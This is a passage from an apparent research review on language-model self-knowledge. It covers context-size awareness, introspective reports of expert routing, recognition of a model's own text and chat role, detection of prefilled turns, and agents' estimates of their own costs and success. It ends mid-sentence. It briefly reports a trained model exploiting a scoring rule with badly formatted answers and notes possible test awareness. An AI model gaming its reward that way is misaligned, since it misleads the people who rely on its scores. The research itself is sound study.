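With n = 1,028 and κ = 4, (n − κ)/κ is 256, so ν = 8. An agent with no information will needlessly archive an average of at least 4 × (1 − 1/8) = 3.5 small blocks. With three bits of information, the minimum average is 4 × (1 − 4/8) = 2. Identifying the large block exactly takes about ten bits. A full list of sizes provides this information, so an agent that has the list archives no small blocks needlessly.

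These are minimum values, and an agent can easily do worse. Three bits could narrow the search to an eighth of the blocks, but about 128 candidates would remain, and an agent choosing among them at random would make 3.9 needless removals on average. A display that pointed to the right block 30% of the time and was otherwise blank would also supply about three bits on average, but it would reduce the average number of needless removals to 2.8.

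An agent with a great many blocks can't make up for a missing list with a rough sense of size. Xu and colleagues prove that noisy estimates of size can supply only limited information about which block is the large one, however many blocks there are. If the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7, the limit for κ = 4 is 2.8 bits. But the information the agent needs keeps growing with the number of blocks.

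Like the results on memory by Yamin and colleagues and by Nayebi, this theorem shows that an agent can't do well without certain information, in this case about its own working memory. But the theorem holds whether the agent gets that information from a dashboard or estimates it internally, so it gives no reason to expect an internal estimate when a dashboard is available.

### Learning to notice a full context

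If the usefulness argument is right, a model without a dashboard will form its own estimate when training rewards it for managing its context well. Xu and colleagues have some evidence on this. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model, to answer research questions with a limited context and tools for managing it. During training, the model got better both at the task and at recognising, without the dashboard, when its context needed attention. The reward didn't include its accuracy at this recognition, so the model wasn't simply learning to answer the test questions.

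All four conditions for a self-model seem to hold in this case. The state of the context affects what the agent should do, and it changes during a task. The agent has at least rough access to that state because the text is in its input. Training rewarded the agent for success at tasks in which managing the context well helps. This is therefore a better test of the usefulness argument than any measurement of an off-the-shelf model, and the result is what the argument predicts.

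This is still weak evidence, because it comes from one small model and Xu and colleagues didn't repeat their runs with different random seeds. The model's answers and its judgement of its context may have improved together simply because reinforcement learning made it better at handling long texts in general. In their own version of the training, Xu and colleagues also penalised the model whenever its context was more than 80% full, which teaches it about fullness more directly than rewarding task success alone would.

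To help separate these explanations, researchers could train a control copy of the model on the same questions, with a context window so large that it never had to manage its context. If its unaided judgement improved just as much, the improvement would not depend on the judgement being useful. They would also need to check whether the trained model uses its own estimate, for instance by finding the estimate in its activations, increasing it and seeing whether the model archives sooner.

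The dashboard remained useful after training. On the questions the model trained on, its success rate was initially 13.3%. The dashboard and its instructions raised this to 20.0% without training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the context tools raised it to 27.3%, and the version that included the dashboard raised it to 31.3%. When the model trained on a different set of tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning reached only 17.3%, so what it had learned didn't carry over very well.

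### Training a model to report its internal states

The size of a context is a property of the text, so anyone with the transcript can count it. Information about the network's own processing would be a closer parallel to proprioception. Geiping proposes three criteria for such information. The state the model reports must exist independently of the report, so that someone with full access to the model's computations can check the report. The state must also be internal, so that nobody can simply read it off the text. And when the state changes naturally, the report must change too, even if the text stays the same.

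Reading a dashboard is not proprioception by the last of these criteria, because the size of the context can't change while the text stays the same. Geiping treats tools that show an agent its own workings as a separate option, and cites the case of a man who lost his sense of body position and learned to control his limbs by watching them.

Geiping's main example is a type of network called a mixture of experts. Many of its layers contain a set of smaller networks, the experts, and a component called a router chooses a few of them to process each token. The main model in the experiments has 32 experts in each of these layers and uses four for each token. Ordinary training never requires a model to report which experts it used. Geiping trained it to answer questions such as which expert the router in layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat" earlier in the conversation. Other questions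 were about its next-token predictions and what they would have been if the network had stopped at an earlier layer.

Training changes the network, so the right answers change too. If the training data contained answers from an older version of the network, the model's internal state would be a poor guide to them. The model could improve only by guessing likely answers from the text, and it would learn to ignore the state it was supposed to report. Geiping therefore took each correct answer from the same run of the network that produced the training error. In a second stage, the model held ordinary conversations and answered questions about them in its own words, and the correct answers again came from its current state.

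To check that the model wasn't just memorising which experts usually go with which words, Geiping compared it with a lookup table. The table gives the most common answer in training for the same word, layer and type of question.

| Question about a word in the conversation | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Which expert did the router rank highest? | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| Which expert came in a given later place, such as third? | 8.6% | 26.5% |
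| What share of the selected experts' total weight did the top one receive? | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| What was the likeliest next token, other than the one that followed? | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| How uncertain was the prediction of the next token? | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| At which layer did the top prediction stop changing? | 40.2% | 42.1% |

Guessing would identify the top expert about 3% of the time. A model trained only on this question reached 70.5%, and it was right in 62.5% of the cases where the lookup table was wrong, so it had evidently learned something about how the network processed each passage. It hardly learned to report routing shares, and it did little better overall than the table at identifying the layer where a prediction settles.

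The strictest test is whether the model's report follows a change that leaves no trace in the text. Such changes happen naturally when two experts are almost tied, because tiny rounding differences can then decide which one the router chooses. These differences depend on whether the computer processes a conversation alone or with others. In these near-ties, the trained model usually named one of the two experts, but it did no better than chance at identifying which of them the router had chosen.

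Geiping also overrode the router's choices. The models that had trained on their own conversations could still identify the expert in use more often than chance, except when Geiping replaced the top expert with a completely random one. A random expert is the hardest to guess from anything else the model knows about the passage. So the model may be inferring which expert the router would probably choose, from much the same information the router has, without detecting the choice itself. In a person, this would be like knowing where your arm is because you remember deciding to move it, which works only if nobody pushes the arm.

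Geiping's third criterion is therefore not fully met. The reports reflect the network's processing of a passage, and when training changed the right answer to a question, the model mostly gave the new one. But the reports don't reliably reflect the small, unpredictable changes for which a separate sense would be most useful.

### What the new reports changed

The training had little effect on the models' other behavior. They were less likely to say they had human attributes, such as a head. Geiping also found slightly better performance on some questions about introspection, and possibly more awareness of being tested. Honesty and the rate of harmful answers were broadly unchanged. Most abilities were preserved, but there were some losses. For example, the score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 88.8% to 77.8% in the model that had learned all the routing questions. Geiping attributes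 such losses to training settings that further tuning could improve.

The models' general self-knowledge did not improve either. Before the training, the main model predicted its own behaviour correctly 41.3% of the time. After the full training, the different versions scored between 38.4% and 39.9%. One version began to report disturbances that Geiping had added to its internal processing, which it had never done before. It reported 20.6% of them, but it also reported a disturbance in 34.9% of the cases where there was none, so it had become more likely to report disturbances but showed no sign that it could detect them.

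This makes sense because training rewarded the models for reporting their routing, but no other task depended on that information. A robot uses its joint angles to calculate how to move its arm, whereas knowing that expert 12 was active doesn't help a model decide what to write next. The experiments therefore show that the models have self-representations they can report, but not that they have self-models.

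The question about uncertainty is different because the answer could be useful to the agent. An agent that could tell when its next step was mostly a guess might look something up first. It is a separate empirical question whether agents learn to judge their chances of success or their remaining budget when doing so improves their results. Geiping shows that a model can learn to put a measure of its uncertainty into words. A natural next step would be to reward the model for acting on that measure, on tasks where checking takes time but a mistake is worse than the delay.

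### Adding the missing channels

Limited access to information about their own state, rather than the lack of a body, therefore keeps language models from having something like proprioception. Ordinary training doesn't show a model its internal states, and most harnesses don't show it how full its context is. Developers can supply either kind of information by displaying it or by training the model to report it.

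A display works best for facts that the harness already has, such as the size of the context or the time since the task began. It is exact and works with models that have had no special training. But Xu and colleagues note that an agent can misread the display or archive something it is about to need. Like the warning light for a weak motor, a display also leaves the model less to work out for itself. If an agent does well with a display, this shows that the information was useful, but not that the agent has formed its own self-model.

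Training is an option for facts that never appear in the text, such as the model's uncertainty about its next word. The two approaches can also be combined. A harness with access to the model's output probabilities could calculate the uncertainty at each step and print it in the context. The model would then be like the man who watches his limbs. This may be good enough for an agent that acts every few seconds, but it would be too slow for decisions the network makes within a single word.

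If an ordinary model can't report its routing, that isn't evidence against the usefulness argument, because nothing in its training made the routing available or useful to it. Poor estimates of context size are slightly harder to explain, because the model always had access to the text. It probably lacked training pressure to track the size, since most pretraining never requires a model to decide what to remove from its own context. Even if training does require this, a developer who adds a dashboard showing context size before training begins may remove the pressure.

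## Do language models recognize their own outputs as their own?

Before a language-model agent can learn about itself from its past actions, it has to distinguish them from everything else in its context. Animals face a similar problem with their senses, and most solve it by tagging the signals they produce themselves.

### How animals tag their own signals

When you move your eyes, the image on your retina shifts, but the room doesn't seem to move. The brain sends a copy of the eye-movement command to the areas that process vision, which use it to correct for the shift. Biologists call this kind of signal a corollary discharge. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) gives examples from nematodes and crickets to songbirds and humans.

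*A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes one of the experiments that introduced the idea in 1950. A fly turns to follow its surroundings when they move, but not when its own movement makes them appear to move. Two researchers rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the apparent motion. Once the fly set off in either direction, it kept circling. A fly that switched off its reflex while moving would not have done this. The researchers concluded that the fly's nervous system predicts the visual result of each movement and subtracts it from the visual signal. With the head rotated, the subtraction made the signal larger.

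Mormyrid fish produce brief electric pulses and detect those of their neighbours. To find out whether the brain recognizes the fish's own pulses by the command to produce them or by how they feel, researchers paralysed a fish so that it still issued commands but produced no pulses. When they delivered an artificial pulse from an electrode just after a command, a midbrain area in the pathway for detecting other fish didn't respond. The command alone was enough for the brain to treat the artificial pulse as the fish's own.

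Human speech seems to involve a comparison as well. Whitford and Ford report that the auditory cortex responds less when people say "ah" than when they listen to a recording of it, but not if researchers distort the sound while the person is speaking. In the usual account, the brain uses the command to speak to predict the sound, then tags the sound it hears as self-produced if the two match.

A language model has no separate copy of the command. The program that runs it picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the context, where the model reads it like any other token. The model has what it needs to compare its predictions with the tokens that follow, because it computes a probability for every possible next token, but it does this for text written by others as well as its own.

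### Why acting through text might make a tag useful

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, point out that nothing in pretraining pushes a model to recognise its own writing, because the text is fixed in advance and the model's predictions can't change what it reads next.

This changes once the model acts. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) shows that a model trained to predict sequences can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about its task. Suppose the training text includes repair logs by engineers who always test a machine before writing "the fuse has blown", so the sentence is reliable evidence of a blown fuse. A model then writes a log without testing anything, and produces the sentence because 30% of the training logs contain it. If it treats its own sentence like an engineer's, it will continue as though the fuse had certainly blown, when it should still put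 the chance at 30%.

*Shaking the foundations* proposes to fix the problem by treating the agent's actions as interventions, so that the agent learns only from their effects. The problem arises only if the original writers knew something that the model doesn't. In that case, an agent that can tell its own sentences from an engineer's has an advantage.

If the usefulness argument is right, a base model shouldn't distinguish its own text from other text. The ability should appear when the model starts to train on its own output, usually during reinforcement learning.

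### More certain when reading its own text

G. and Lindsey looked for this ability in how uncertain a model is about the next token. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's output:

H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the probability of token v, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. H is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 if only two tokens are possible and they are equally likely. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, the median H was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web pages, which is roughly an even choice among six tokens. But web pages differ from chat answers in subject and format as well as in who wrote them.

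In a fairer comparison, five chat models from different developers answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all five sets of answers, presented as its own side of the conversation. Every model had its lowest average entropy on the answers it had written. If one model's answers were easier to predict than the others', all five models should have been most certain when reading them.

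The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The base version of Llama, before post-training, had almost the same entropy on all five sets. That test is incomplete because the chat version of Llama, not the base model, had written the "own" answers. G. and Lindsey addressed this with OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies from several stages of training. Each copy read answers it had written itself.

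| Stage of training | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Imitation of example answers | Lower entropy than on other models' text | Higher entropy |
| Learning from preferences between answers | Lower entropy | Lower entropy |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | Lower entropy, slightly wider gap | Lower entropy, wider gap |

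This result fits poorly with the usefulness argument. The base model behaves as predicted, but the effect appears earlier in training than the argument predicts. The imitation and preference stages used off-policy text, so the model was not acting or facing the consequences of its own output. Recognizing its own text therefore can't have helped it act better during those stages.

G. and Lindsey suggest that the effect may be a by-product. Post-training makes a model more confident during the assistant's turn, so it usually assigns high probability to its own tokens there, which makes it more confident still. Reinforcement learning then widened the gap, as we would expect if recognition were useful. But this result comes from one model, and G. and Lindsey cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning lowered entropy even when the rewards were random. The widening might therefore have little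 to do with recognition being useful.

### The role of surprise

To find out how a model's input affects its uncertainty, G. and Lindsey added a single token to a fixed context and varied how unlikely that token was. A token's surprise is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model had given it. When a model samples from its own unaltered probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy H, so they measured surprise relative to H. The change in entropy at the next step roughly followed a straight line:

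ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

A token that is more surprising than expected raises the model's uncertainty, and a less surprising one lowers it. The sensitivity of uncertainty to this difference, a, was similar in the chat and base models. The constant β was near zero for web text but strongly negative in chat format, where uncertainty fell even when a token was exactly as surprising as expected.

They also found directions in the activations that track how surprising the latest token was. Pushing the activations towards high surprise made the output less certain, and pushing them towards low surprise made it more certain, so the model uses its information about surprise. A similar push along directions that track entropy had almost no effect, even though a probe can read them.

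This resembles the comparison in human speech, since surprise measures how far the input departs from the model's own prediction. But the base model computes surprise too, and low surprise means only that the model could have predicted the text, as it could a nursery rhyme it has memorised.

### Familiar text and other personas

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) tested whether familiarity is enough for a model to claim a text as its own. G. showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct short passages and asked whether it had written them. The model gave "Me" a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own one-sentence summaries of news articles, and near zero for human summaries and for famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence. Its entropy on the famous texts is very low, so its answer can't depend on predictability alone.

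Yet the same model was about as likely to claim authorship of summaries written by its base version as of its own. It can also recognize famous authors from a few snippets, and G. found signs that it does this in much the same layers and token positions it uses to recognize its own text. The model may therefore recognize its own style in roughly the way it recognizes Shakespeare's. This would still be information about itself, but another model could learn the same information from enough of the first model's output.

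G. then told the model to play each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model summarised 30 news articles as each character. It then judged whether it had written the summaries, both as each character and as the Assistant, the default character that post-training creates. On average, the model playing a character gave a probability of 0.78 to having written that character's summaries. As the Assistant, it claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05, although the same weights had produced both.

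The Assistant's answers can be predicted fairly well from an entropy gap, H_Assistant − H_persona, both measured on the persona's text. The larger the gap, the less likely the Assistant was to claim the text as its own (a correlation of −0.81). The same formula doesn't work when the pirate judges the dragon's text, which suggests that judging depends on more than the reader and the writer. For characters very unlike the Assistant, a better predictor is how much more certain the judging character is than the Assistant would be on the same text. G. tried 22 other characters in place of the Assistant as the point of comparison, and none worked as consistently. G. suggests that the model is comparing "I wrote this" with "the Assistant wrote this", but the evidence is only correlational.

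Steering shows that the model's answer depends only loosely on the text. Pushing the activations along a direction related to entropy made the model say it had written nearly every summary, including those written by humans, and pushing the other way made it deny writing nearly all of them. Steering changed how likely the model was to answer "Me" but didn't make it better at telling its own summaries from human ones. The effect came mainly through the tokens before the summary rather than those in the summary.

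A sentence in the prompt, such as one telling a language model that it is a pirate, can change which texts the model treats as its own. The model therefore recognises something closer to a character than to a network. By contrast, a robot's physical properties, such as the length of its legs, don't depend on what it is told.

### Explicit reports and their confounds

G. and Lindsey found that stated verdicts about authorship don't depend on the surprise signal. They asked Llama to think of a food and describe it, but started its answer with "Haggis is". They had told the model there was a 50% chance that someone had written the beginning of its answer, and required it to give a verdict at the end. In the five topics where short insertions were reliably detectable, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99.

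As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later tokens. G. and Lindsey replaced the stored results for the user's question with those from a question specifically about haggis. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The replacement worked even when they made it after the model had finished its answer, so the model must compare the answer with the question when it gives its verdict. The part of the change along the surprise and entropy directions had no effect, and the rest reproduced the full result.

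One interpretation is that the model compares what it intended to say with what appears in its answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* proposes a similar check. If the model does make such a comparison, it would be the closest thing to a corollary discharge in a language model, though it operates only on request. But the replaced results also contain information about the question. "Haggis is" would be an abrupt start to an answer to "Think of a food" but a normal one to "Describe haggis". A model that only checked whether the answer suited the question could give the same judgments about its answers.

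Another problem with asking models to pick out their own work is that they can score well by choosing the better text. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, describes the task as attributing authorship from regularities in the text, without any memory of having written it. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models and found that they often chose the better text. The models were nearly always right when the other text came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance against stronger ones. When they compared two texts, the rate at which they recognised their own correlated with the rate at which they preferred it (R² of 0.61 to 0.89, depending on the type of task).

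Differences in quality don't fully explain self-recognition. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurately each model would pick out its own text against that of an equally capable model, and 21 of the 23 model configurations were still above chance. But a little training could change which text a model claimed as its own. One model trained to claim another model's answers also ranked those answers 1.14 places higher when it acted as a judge.

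Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text the model had not written into the assistant's turn. In one test, the inserted text argued for an option the model consistently rejects, such as choosing blockbuster games over indie games. When asked whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35% of the insertions, depending on the method, and raised no false alarms. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of inserted reasoning.

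Models almost never mentioned that someone had replaced one of their turns when Wang and colleagues only asked them to continue the conversation. In coding transcripts, some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded than if it had failed. Claude Opus 4.5 also cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left behind, and removing them changed its answers. A model that relies on such clues might not notice a carefully forged turn.

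### The same text in three roles

A chat template, the fixed format in which a program presents a conversation to a model, also labels each message as coming from the assistant, the user or the system (the developer's instructions). In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what models do with this label. They wrote 150 neutral texts, such as a description of a ledger page, and placed each one, unchanged, in all three roles. The model being tested hadn't written any of the texts.

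For each layer, they measured the distances between the model's internal states for the three versions. The ratio for the assistant role is

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS)/2)

where D_US is the distance between the user and system versions, and the other two are the distances from the assistant version to each of them. If D_US is 2 and the others are 8, R_A is 0.25, so the assistant version stands well apart. Li and colleagues calculated the same ratio for the other two roles. A layer carries a self-index if R_A is the smallest of the three in at least 80% of the test texts. A model has a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third of the network carries it.

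By this standard, 13 of 25 openly available models had a self-index. Li and colleagues then asked each model who had written the message. Seven recognised the messages in their own role, and all seven had a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of this would be 0.004. This calculation assumes the models are independent, although several come from the same developers.

A model counted as having "recognised" its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for its own role than for the others, so the label covers a wide range of results. With reasoning switched on, gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97% of messages in its own role and for none in the other roles. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B answered "you" for 17% of messages in its own role and at most 5% in the others. Some models had the index but did not use it to answer the question. GLM-4.6V-Flash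 had it in all 40 layers, but without reasoning it gave "you" a probability of 0.55 for its own messages and 0.54 for someone else's.

### Removing and installing the index

To test whether the index affects behaviour, Li and colleagues edited it in six of the seven models that recognised their own messages. At each layer they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of the same text differed most. They then changed the model's state x to match the other version's state y along those directions only:

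x ← x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

Here B contains the eight directions. Removal gives an assistant message the user version's values along these directions, and installation gives a user message the assistant version's values. After removal, the models answered "you" at most 7% of the time. Installation made them answer "you" more often for user messages, by 9% to 126% of the original difference between the roles. Changing eight random directions instead had little effect. The models could still multiply two numbers and report the last number in the message.

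The edits are informative because removing so few directions was enough, and because the same directions affected a task that didn't mention authorship. Removing enough directions was bound to work, since the two versions contain the same text and any difference in the answers must come from differences between their internal states.

That task was a number-guessing game. In one message, the writer says they have chosen a secret number. If this message is in the assistant's role, the model has chosen the number and should reply "Go ahead". If it is in the user's role, the model should guess. Removal made gpt-oss-120b guess in every game where it should have said "Go ahead". Installation raised the share of games in which gpt-oss-20b acted as the number-setter by 56 to 72 percentage points, depending on the instructions.

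The results were less uniform elsewhere. In Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, removal almost eliminated the answer "you" but didn't change the model's part in the game at all. The edits left the role label untouched, so the model could presumably still get its role from there. Two other models acted as the number-setter no matter who had announced it, so Li and colleagues didn't edit them in the game. In each of the nine combinations of model, mode and instructions that they did test, at least one edit worked as predicted, and no edit had the opposite effect.

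This is good causal evidence that some models use information about which messages are in their own role, but not that they recognise what they wrote. If a harness pastes another model's message into the assistant's turn, the self-index should mark it as the model's own, while the entropy that G. and Lindsey measured should be higher than for text the model wrote. The paralysed fish made a similar mistake when its brain treated an electrode's pulse as the fish's own because the pulse came just after a command.

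### How much is formatting?

The self-index might be little more than a response to formatting. In Qwen3.8-27B, the template puts an empty reasoning block before each earlier assistant message, but not before user or system messages. Without that block, and with reasoning switched off, the model's probability of answering "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. Only nine of its 64 layers still set the message apart, all in the first fifth of the network, so the model would no longer count as having a self-index.

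All seven models that recognised their own messages, and 11 of the 13 with a self-index, have templates that add something to assistant messages besides the role name. Of the 12 models that neither recognised their own messages nor have a self-index, at least seven have templates that mark assistant messages only by the role name. The probability that all seven recognisers would have extra formatting by chance is at most about 0.02, by the same calculation that gave 0.004 for the index.

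But formatting can't be the whole explanation. Phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have the index without it. When Li and colleagues blocked the extra tokens in the two gpt-oss models, the larger one answered "you" for 94% of its own messages, down from 97%, and the smaller one for 61%, down from 77%. Qwen3.8-27B has no empty block when reasoning is switched on, and it still claimed 63% of its own messages. Installation also worked on user messages, which have none of this formatting, but it copied internal states that the formatting may have helped to produce.

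A formatting cue can still give a model useful information about itself. The empty block reliably marks an assistant message in that template, though the model then has less to infer.

### Why do 12 models show neither level?

The 12 models without a self-index, nearly half of the total, probably still have information about roles, since every model has to tell a question from an answer. The self-index requires the assistant version to differ more from the user and system versions than those two differ from each other. In these 12 models, the difference between user and system messages usually had more effect on the next-token predictions. This could be sensible for a model that mainly needs to know whose instructions take priority.

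The test itself also accounts for some of the 12. In the main version, the conversation opens with the message being tested, though few real conversations open with an assistant message. When Li and colleagues used a more natural order, in which the message answers a request, Gemma-4-31B recognised its own messages, although it had shown neither level in the main version. Only four of the 17 models tested this way showed neither level, though the two sets of models are not identical. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 70% of texts would also give three of the 12 a self-index.

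Recognition was not clearly related to general ability, as measured by a test of graduate-level science, and was only modestly related to the total number of parameters. Qwen3.8-27B has the index, but Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, which share its architecture, do not. Li and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from training, particularly reinforcement learning in an agent harness, where a model has to keep its own records apart from everything else. That is what the usefulness argument would predict. However, the two older Qwen models also lack the empty reasoning block, so the models differ in template as well as training. The block can't explain the whole difference, because Qwen3.8-27B still claimed most of its messages as its own without the block when it could reason, and the older models claimed almost none.

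Training may also have done little to encourage a self-index in the 12 models. The template labels every message with its role, so a model can use the label whenever authorship matters, and ordinary chat training rarely requires working out who wrote what. A self-index would be more useful to an agent, since a forged or misattributed record could cause errors over many steps.

Li and colleagues suggest comparing copies of one model from before and after agent training. A fair test would keep the template the same and include a control copy given as much reinforcement learning on single questions, which involve no earlier actions to track. Researchers could then give both copies long transcripts that mix their own tool calls with another agent's, all in the assistant's role. If models learn to recognize their own outputs because doing so is useful, the copy with agent training should be better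 at telling which calls it made, and should rely on that information when deciding what still needs doing.

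## Do language-model agents learn their own limits when it would help them?

An agent that can identify its own past actions can use them as evidence of what it can do. It might notice that a task is beyond it and stop, or ask for help before using up its budget. If self-models form wherever self-knowledge is useful, language-model agents should have a model of their own abilities. Tests from late 2025 and 2026 suggest that they have only a crude one. But the agents' training may never have made this knowledge useful, so the tests are weaker evidence against the usefulness argument than they seem.

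### Estimating the remaining cost

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can estimate how many more resources a task will require. They used five models available in April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), questions that require several searches (Search-R1), fixing software bugs (SWE-bench) and running a simulated warehouse. The agent had to budget money, time and storage space in the warehouse, and its own tokens in the other tasks.

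Each agent first did the task with no budget limit, while the researchers recorded how many tokens each turn used. They then replayed the record to the same model, pausing after each turn. At each pause, the model saw the work so far and the tokens used, and had to estimate a range for the tokens still needed or answer "impossible". This keeps the tokens used for estimating out of the task's total. Only text carries over between a language-model agent's turns, so replay gives the model nearly everything it had at the time, though it would be a strange way to test a robot.

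If a run succeeded and the true remaining cost R fell between the model's lower limit L and upper limit U, the estimate scored

max(0, 1 − (U − L)/R)

and otherwise it scored zero. If the true cost is 1,000 tokens, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6, and a range of 0 to 2,000 scores nothing because it is too wide to be useful.

The estimates were poor. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, in the warehouse task, where its ranges contained the true cost 50.2% of the time. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, and weaker models were generally more optimistic than stronger ones.

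The most successful agents weren't always the best estimators. On Search-R1, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks (75.8%), but its ranges contained the true cost only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between success and the quality of the estimates, but they are inconsistent about which measure of quality they mean. The warehouse has no success rate, so the correlation uses at most 15 combinations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.7. The two abilities could be more closely related than the reported correlation suggests.

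An estimate is most useful in a run that is going to fail, but the models' warnings came late in those runs. After a failing run had used 60% of its budget, the models still called it feasible more than 70% of the time. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

The warnings were still worth acting on. Stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were largest in the warehouse and on SWE-bench, and close to zero on Search-R1, where runs usually ended before any warning. Lin and colleagues calculated these figures from recorded runs, so no agent stopped because of its own estimate.

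### Predicting success

An agent's predictions of its own success can be wrong in two ways. The agent is badly calibrated if it gives tasks a 90% chance of success and completes only 30% of them. It discriminates badly if its successes and failures get similar estimates. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. An agent that gave every success 90% and every failure 80% would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated, because it would fail every task it gave an 80% chance.

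In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had language models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A second instance of the same model estimated the chance of success before each attempt, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code. The second instance could read files but couldn't run anything.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
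|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average estimate three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code didn't make the estimates better at separating successes from failures, and may have made them slightly worse. With only 100 tasks, the difference could easily be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

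The models became more doubtful as they watched an attempt unfold, but their doubts were mostly a poor guide to which attempts would fail. Claude Opus 4.5 lost confidence in 97% of attempts, and lost slightly more in those that went on to succeed. Asking the models to look for bugs before giving a final estimate reduced their overconfidence. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about the same amount for successful and failed attempts. It lowered the other two models' estimates more for failed attempts, but Kaddour and colleagues had too few tasks to be sure of that difference.

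Barkan, Black and Sourbut had reported a similar pattern in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025). They gave ten models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 499 software bugs to fix and asked them to estimate their chance of success again after every tool call. All ten were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less so during a task. Only four were significantly better at the end of a task than at the first step at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. The Claude Sonnet models quickly became confident on tasks they would solve, but their confidence also rose, more slowly, on tasks they would fail. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

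### When failure costs money

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models use their estimates. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A success earned a dollar and a failure lost one, so a model with probability p of success could expect to make

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars

and should accept only if p is above one half. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting everything would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect judge of its own ability would make 50 cents per contract offered.

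The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Some learned from the results. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Sonnet could already tell better than chance which tasks it could solve, and this ability didn't improve, but failing made it cautious enough to profit from it.

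This is the best evidence so far that language models use estimates of their own ability when making decisions, which would make those estimates a self-model, though a poor one. It isn't conclusive, because the model gave its estimate alongside its decision and may have just kept the two consistent. A stronger test would be to change the estimate inside the network and check whether the decision changes accordingly. Barkan and colleagues also had to turn off the models' reasoning, since a model that could reason first might solve the whole task before giving its estimate.

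### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small openly available model, to make better estimates in Sokoban. At first, it correctly predicted whether a run would succeed only 25.5% of the time. Training it to imitate correct answers raised this to about 90%, which suggests that the model already had much of the information it needed and mainly had to learn how to answer. But accuracy can be misleading when most runs fail, because a model that always answers "impossible" will usually be right. Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.8% accuracy on the same puzzle, but none of the ranges it estimated contained the true value.

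Ranges were harder to teach. In Sokoban, the share that contained the true token count rose from 10.5% to 47% after imitation followed by reinforcement learning. The same method did better on other tasks, reaching 57% on Search-R1 and 79% in the warehouse. Teaching the model to give ranges 1,000 tokens wide raised the Sokoban share above 90%, but the middle of the range was typically off by 170%. Reinforcement learning without imitation failed completely, because the model either answered "impossible" every time or exploited the scoring with badly formatted answers. Models trained to estimate on one task kept only 17 to 36% of their score on another.

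Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the same Qwen model while it acted. In results from October 2026, the agent played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. At every step it chose an action and stated its confidence, c, that the attempt would eventually succeed. Besides a reward for success, it received

1 − (c − Y)²

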